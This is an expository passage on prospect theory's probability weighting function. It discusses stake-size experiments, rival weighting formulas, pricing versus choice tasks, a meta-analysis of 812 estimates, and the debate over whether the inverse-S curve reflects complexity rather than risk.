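In prospect theory, w depends only on probabilities, so raising the stakes should change v(x) and leave w alone. Fehr-Duda and colleagues tested this in Beijing, where a research budget could cover stakes that mattered to participants. Each student valued 28 prospects framed as gains and the same 28 framed as losses. Half of the prospects had outcomes from 4 to 55 yuan, and half from 65 to 950 yuan. The small-stakes prospects had an expected payoff of about one hour's wage, and the largest prize exceeded the students' average monthly disposable income of about 700 yuan. Every student was paid for one randomly chosen small-stakes decision and one large-stakes decision.

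The students were more cautious about large gains at every probability except 95%. For losses, larger stakes made them more cautious at some probabilities and less at others. Fehr-Duda and colleagues then allowed v and w to differ between the two levels of stakes. For gains, the exponent of v barely changed, rising from 0.47 to 0.51, but the elevation of w fell from 1.30 to 0.98. (The article's text gives the second elevation as 0.913, but its estimated change of −0.324 implies 0.98.) Their parameters give the following weights.

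| Prospects in Beijing | w(0.1) | w(0.5) | w(0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gains | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Large gains | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Small losses | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Large losses | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

Small gains stand out from the other three rows. With small stakes, the students were far more optimistic about gains than their loss curve would suggest, but with large stakes the two curves nearly coincide. The 73% with an inverse-S curve changed their weighting with the stakes, while the near-linear group did not.

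These results suggest that small stakes alone don't explain the convex curves in Jena, which lie below the diagonal. In Beijing, the smallest amounts, worth about $0.50 to $7, produced the highest and most strongly curved weighting function. However, the two experiments also differed in method and country.

It is harder to settle whether w itself changed in Beijing. The estimated change in the exponent of v has a standard error of 0.16, so a substantial change in the exponent could have gone undetected. Also, if v is a power function and w is fixed, multiplying all the outcomes by ten must multiply the certainty equivalent by ten. A single power function therefore cannot represent people becoming more cautious as prizes grow, and if v is estimated with one, the change will tend to show up in w. Fehr-Duda and colleagues report that their conclusion also holds when v is an expo-power function,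 which allows proportional caution to grow.

Bouchouicha and Vieider (2017), in *Accommodating stake effects under prospect theory*, examined how much the result depends on this choice. In their first experiment, 45 economics students at the University of Reading valued prospects with top prizes from £10 to £200, at probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Two randomly selected students played one of their choices for real money. At a probability of 0.5, the group was risk seeking for the smallest prize and risk averse for the largest.

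With a power function for v, Bouchouicha and Vieider reproduced the Beijing result. Prizes of £60 or more raised Prelec's β by 0.21, which lowered the weight of an even chance from 0.60 to 0.50. They then replaced the power function with a logarithmic one, v(x) = ln(1 + γx)/γ, where a positive γ makes it concave. (This γ is unrelated to the curvature of w.) The increase in β shrank to 0.04 and was no longer statistically significant, and the weight of an even chance fell only from 0.59 to 0.57.

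Their estimates for the logarithmic model show that v can produce the shift from risk seeking to risk aversion as stakes rise, without any change in w. With γ = 0.016 and a fixed weight of 0.59 for an even chance, a 50% chance of £20 is worth about £11 in the model, a little more than its expected value. A 50% chance of £60 is worth about £30, its expected value, and a 50% chance of £200 is worth about £83, well below the expected £100. The logarithmic model also fitted the data significantly better than the power model.

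This makes the assumed value function a plausible source of the Beijing result, but the Reading experiment does not rule out a real change in w. The increase of 0.04 has a standard error of 0.08, so the data are compatible with an increase of almost 0.2. Bouchouicha and Vieider also had less information for separating v from w at small stakes than the Beijing experiment had, because their prospects had nonzero lower outcomes only when the top prize was £200. Like Fehr-Duda and colleagues, they found that the expo-power function did not remove the effect. Of the value functions they tried, only the logarithmic one removed it.

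Their second experiment used hypothetical prizes from £200 to £100,000, with 41 students in the analysis. The logarithmic function again removed the effect when they divided low from high stakes at £2,000. When they compared the two smallest prizes, £200 and £400, with all the larger ones, part of the effect remained, and the weight of an even chance fell from 0.48 to 0.40. The middle of the curve also became flatter, whereas in Beijing it had become slightly steeper as stakes rose. For losses, they found no systematic effect of stakes, in agreement with the Beijing data and most other studies. Both experiments thus found a lower curve for large gains, at least under some assumptions about v, but its curvature changed differently in each.

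## How well does the inverse S hold up under other formulas, tasks and explanations?

The assumed value function also affects which weighting formula fits best, as does the assumption about how people make errors.

### Rival formulas

To compare the formulas, Stott asked 96 people at the University of Warwick to make 90 choices each between prospects with two outcomes. The outcomes ran from £0 to £40,000, and each participant played one choice for real, scaled down to a top prize of £5. A choice rule gives the probability of choosing one prospect over another, given their values. Stott combined four choice rules with eight value functions and eight weighting functions to make 256 models, and fitted every model to each participant's choices separately. Stott then ranked the models by fit, with a penalty for each extra parameter.

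A model combining a power value function, Prelec's one-parameter weighting formula and a logit choice rule had the best average rank, 48.9 out of 256. Under the logit rule, the probability of choosing a prospect rises along an S-shaped curve as its advantage in value grows. The margins were small. Replacing the weighting formula with Prelec's two-parameter version gave an average rank of 53.8, which was not significantly worse. The Goldstein-Einhorn formula did significantly worse, with an average rank of 57.6.

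In Stott's comparison, the ranking of the weighting formulas depended on the other components of the model. Averaged over all the models, Prelec's two-parameter formula came first and his one-parameter formula fourth. When Stott left out the components that performed worse than average, the one-parameter formula came first and the two-parameter formula third.

How much a second parameter improves the fit of Prelec's weighting function can depend on the value function. If the value function is straight, v(x) = x, the weighting function w has to account for all of a person's caution. But Prelec's one-parameter curve always gives a 50% chance a weight above 1/e, or about 0.37, so the model can't value a 50% chance of £10,000 at less than about £3,700. A second parameter removes this limit by lowering the whole curve. A concave value function also removes it, and the second parameter then improves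 the fit much less.

Stott's probabilities ran only from 0.1 to 0.9, a range in which the formulas are hard to tell apart. For example, a Goldstein-Einhorn curve with a curvature of 0.6 and an elevation of 0.8 gives weights of 0.18 at 10% and 0.75 at 90%. A two-parameter Prelec curve matched to those two points differs from it by only 0.02 at 50%. But at a probability of one in a thousand, the Goldstein-Einhorn curve gives a weight of 0.013 and the Prelec curve 0.037. The ranking is therefore little help in choosing a formula for rare events.

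Stott's estimates also cast doubt on the inverse S. With the Goldstein-Einhorn formula, the median curvature was 0.96, close to the value of 1 at which the inverse S disappears. In the eight earlier studies that Stott tabulates, curvature ranged from 0.44 to 1.59 and was below 0.8 in six. Stott's median elevation of 1.40 was higher than the elevation in any of those studies. Stott's two medians give weights of 0.15, 0.58 and 0.92 to probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so the curve lies above the diagonal at all three.

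The median exponent of v was only 0.19, so this curve does not describe people who like gambling. With these values, a 50% chance of £10,000 is worth about £590. Elevation and the exponent of v are again hard to separate, although Stott chose the questions to reduce this problem. Stott suggests that the large nominal prizes or the use of payment may also have contributed to the unusual estimates.

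The median curve was nearly straight even though many participants apparently had nonlinear curves, which bent in different directions. None of the ten best models had linear weights, and the winning model did significantly better than every model outside that group.

### Pricing and choosing

Stott's participants chose between prospects, whereas many estimates that show an inverse S come from certainty equivalents, which are a kind of price. William Harbaugh, Kate Krause and Lise Vesterlund (2010) compared the two tasks in *The Fourfold Pattern of Risk Attitudes in Choice and Pricing Tasks*. When participants priced gambles, their risk attitudes showed the usual reversals between small and large probabilities and between gains and losses. When they chose between a gamble and its expected value, their decisions could not be distinguished from random choice. The difference also appeared when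 the same people did both tasks, and it remained after they had a chance to review their answers.

Fehr-Duda and Epper reply that the result may depend on the gambles used. Estimates from earlier experiments show why the selection matters. Gonzalez and Wu's median curve gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.23, but their value function is so concave that a 10% chance of $100 is worth only about $5. Someone with these parameters would take a sure $10 despite overweighting the small probability. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, the same prospect is worth about $15, and the person would take the gamble. A choice between a gamble and its expected value therefore depends on both v and w. This does not explain why the same people responded differently when pricing gambles and when choosing, since prospect theory applies one v and one w to both tasks.

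Other choice experiments have also produced curves that are not an inverse S. Nathaniel Wilcox (2015), in *Unusual Estimates of Probability Weighting Functions*, estimated w from choices without assuming a formula for v or w, though he needed assumptions about random error. He mostly found "optimists", who overweight the best outcome at every probability, as Stott's median curve does. When he included pairs of similar prospects that encourage people to take shortcuts in a further experiment, the estimated curves became flatter.

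Glenn Harrison and J. Todd Swarthout (2016) examined losses in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, using choices that undergraduates and MBA students made for substantial real payments. Most participants appeared to subtract a loss from their endowment and evaluate what was left. The model that best described their choices used rank-based decision weights but did not treat gains and losses differently. This is stronger evidence against separate curves for gains and losses in such experiments than against nonlinear weighting.

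Asking for choices does not always remove the inverse S, however, since Wu and Gonzalez's ladders consisted entirely of choices.

### The average of 812 estimates

*Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combines 812 sets of estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries. In its statistical model, each published estimate is a noisy measurement of a true value for that study, and the true values vary around a common mean. The model pulls imprecise estimates toward the mean more than precise ones. It also analyzes the parameters of v and w together, because their errors tend to be correlated. For estimates published without standard errors, including Tversky and Kahneman's, the model predicts the standard errors from features of the study.

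The average curvature of w was 0.68 (95% credible interval 0.66 to 0.70), and the average elevation was 0.98 (0.95 to 1.02). For gains, the average exponent of v was 0.67. Imai and colleagues conclude that people are on average neither optimistic nor pessimistic about probabilities, but that they are insensitive to differences between them.

The conclusion about optimism is less definite than the narrow interval suggests. Imai and colleagues pooled the estimates by treating the elevation in the Goldstein-Einhorn formula and the inverse of Prelec's β as the same quantity, with about half of the elevation estimates coming from each formula. But an elevation of 1 puts the crossing point at 0.5 in the first formula and at 0.37 in the second, so the same averages give a somewhat different curve in each.

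| Curve | w(0.1) | w(0.5) | w(0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average parameters, Goldstein-Einhorn formula | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Average parameters, Prelec's two-parameter formula | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Tversky and Kahneman's median | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.71 |

Both average curves are an inverse S, but they underweight a 90% chance only about half as much as the 1992 curve does.

The direction of the curvature is consistent across the literature. Only 7.7% of the published estimates were above 1, and these tended to be imprecise. Imai and colleagues estimate a 99.2% probability that the true curvature in a new study would be below 1. They found no significant sign that journals had favored the expected result for curvature after removing the most extreme 1% of estimates. With those included, the imprecise estimates leaned toward higher values, whereas a preference for publishing inverse-S curves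 would have made them lean lower.

The size of the curvature is much harder to predict. Differences in method, participants, payment and location explained only 21.5% of the variation between studies in curvature and 20.9% in elevation. The measurement procedure was the most useful predictor of curvature, but it explained only roughly 8% of the total variation between studies.

Lists that elicit certainty equivalents gave, on average, a curvature parameter 0.17 lower (a flatter curve) and an exponent of v 0.25 higher than choices between two prospects, with no clear difference in elevation. The differences in curvature and exponent could produce much of the conflict between pricing and choosing. Suppose choices yield a curvature of 0.75, an exponent of 0.55 and an elevation of 1. A 10% chance of $100 is then worth about $4. Applying the average differences gives a curvature of 0.58 and an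 exponent of 0.80 for the lists, which makes the same prospect worth about $15. A 90% chance of $100 is worth about $73 in both cases. The lists would therefore show risk seeking for the small probability and risk aversion for the large one, while the choices would show risk aversion for both.

Studies that use lists may differ from the others in ways that Imai and colleagues did not record, so the comparison does not prove that the procedure causes the difference. Imai and colleagues cite evidence that it does from an experiment in which Bouchouicha and colleagues presented identical choices in lists and one at a time.

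### Is the curve about risk at all?

If the procedure affects the answers this much, the inverse S may partly reflect the difficulty of valuing a prospect. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this by removing the risk. Participants saw a description of 100 boxes, for example 10 containing $25 and 90 containing nothing. The lottery version paid the contents of one box drawn at random. The other version, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, paid the average of all 100 boxes for certain, which in this example is $2.50. A mirror is worth exactly that average, so any other valuation is a mistake.

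The main experiment had 184 online participants, who valued lotteries and mirrors by choosing between the boxes and a list of sure amounts. Each had a 20% chance of receiving the outcome of one choice. On average, they overvalued mirrors with few winning boxes and undervalued mirrors with many, almost exactly as they did with lotteries. The pattern reversed for losses in both versions. The deviations from expected value, summed over the tasks at low and high probabilities, were 97% as large for mirrors as for lotteries. Participants who deviated more with mirrors also tended to deviate more with lotteries. The correlation was 0.62 in a measure that also included the loss aversion tasks.

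Oprea concludes that much of what looks like probability weighting is a response to complexity. Difficult arithmetic does not seem to be the cause, since describing the prospects with four boxes instead of 100 made little difference. Among 113 students paid five times as much, the pattern was weaker for both lotteries and mirrors, and it was 82% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries.

Some participants may have misunderstood the mirrors. The behavioral scientist Uri Simonsohn makes this objection on the blog Data Colada, based on a critique he wrote with Daniel Banki, Robert Walatka and George Wu. They found that 75% of Oprea's participants, across all versions of the experiment, made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. Among the other 25%, the median valuation of mirrors equaled expected value, while the median valuation of lotteries followed prospect theory. Simonsohn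 also reports that 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance. In earlier experiments the rate was about 3%.

Careless answers alone can produce an inverse S. Suppose two thirds of participants value each mirror correctly and the rest answer at random between $0 and $25, for an average of $12.50. The mean valuation of the 10% mirror is then $5.83 instead of $2.50, and that of the 90% mirror is $19.17 instead of $22.50. Dividing these means by $25 gives apparent weights of 0.23 and 0.77, although nobody in the example has an inverse-S weighting curve. The median valuations would stay close to the correct amounts.

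The dispute therefore depends partly on whether to use means or medians. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, shows that the mean valuations of mirrors still deviate significantly in the predicted direction among participants who made no comprehension mistakes. About 75% of the deviations go in that direction, for both lotteries and mirrors. He adds that the comprehension questions were meant to teach the rules, and that mistakes became much rarer as participants worked through them. His main evidence is the correlation between lottery and mirror valuations, which also remains among participants who made no mistakes.

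The direction of the deviations is weak evidence against careless answering. On a scale from $0 to $25, a random answer is too high for a 10% mirror nine times out of ten and too low for a 90% mirror equally often. For mirrors at 25% and 75%, random answers err in the predicted direction three times out of four. Random answers alone would therefore produce a pattern at least as lopsided as the one Oprea reports. They could also produce the correlation, as Simonsohn notes, because people who answer carelessly about mirrors probably do the same with lotteries. But this doesn't show that the participants without comprehension mistakes were careless, and some may have understood the rules and still used a rough shortcut.

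Choices between two options offer a better test, since random answers push the share choosing each option toward 50% at every probability. Simonsohn describes an experiment by Wu in which participants were more willing to gamble on unlikely gains than on likely ones, but showed no such difference with riskless mirrors of the gambles. But only about half took the gamble with a 10% chance of winning, so the experiment provides little evidence of outright risk seeking.

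Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, used a similar approach to study the common-ratio effect in more than 4,000 participants. They checked whether people understood that the riskless tasks involved no risk, and in some versions they emphasized the point. After they addressed confusion about this, the effect remained strong in the risky tasks but became much weaker in the riskless ones. They attribute the remaining effect in the riskless tasks to causes that do not imply mistakes in the risky ones. They did not estimate weighting curves, but their results suggest that much of the similarity in behavior between the two kinds of task comes from people mistaking riskless tasks for risky ones.

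A real similarity between risky and riskless tasks would not necessarily count against the weighting function. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that riskless tasks can produce the same patterns but rejects the idea that complexity should replace probability weighting. He points out that Kahneman and Tversky based their theory on general principles of perception and never regarded its departures from expected utility as rational. In his view, complexity helps to explain why people weight probabilities as they do. Oprea's position is closer to this than some of his critics suggest. In *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, he objects to the claim that his article rejects prospect theory, which he calls a descriptive theory. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether the curve reflects what people want or a mistake they would benefit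 from correcting.

Imai and colleagues favor explanations in which the curve comes from imprecise perception of probabilities. In a simple version, a person registers the log odds of an event with some noise and compensates by moving the estimate toward a typical value m. The perceived log odds are then

γ × (true log odds) + (1 − γ) × m,

where γ is smaller when perception is noisier. This is the Goldstein-Einhorn formula, with ln δ = (1 − γ)m. If the typical value is even odds, then m = 0, and a γ of 0.68 turns a 10% chance into 18%. Unlike careless answering, this process would affect choices as well as prices. It also implies that clearer information should straighten the curve. Imai and colleagues cite an experiment by Oprea and Vieider that fits this prediction. Participants received full descriptions of the prospects as well as sample outcomes, which added no new information, and their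 insensitivity to probability disappeared.
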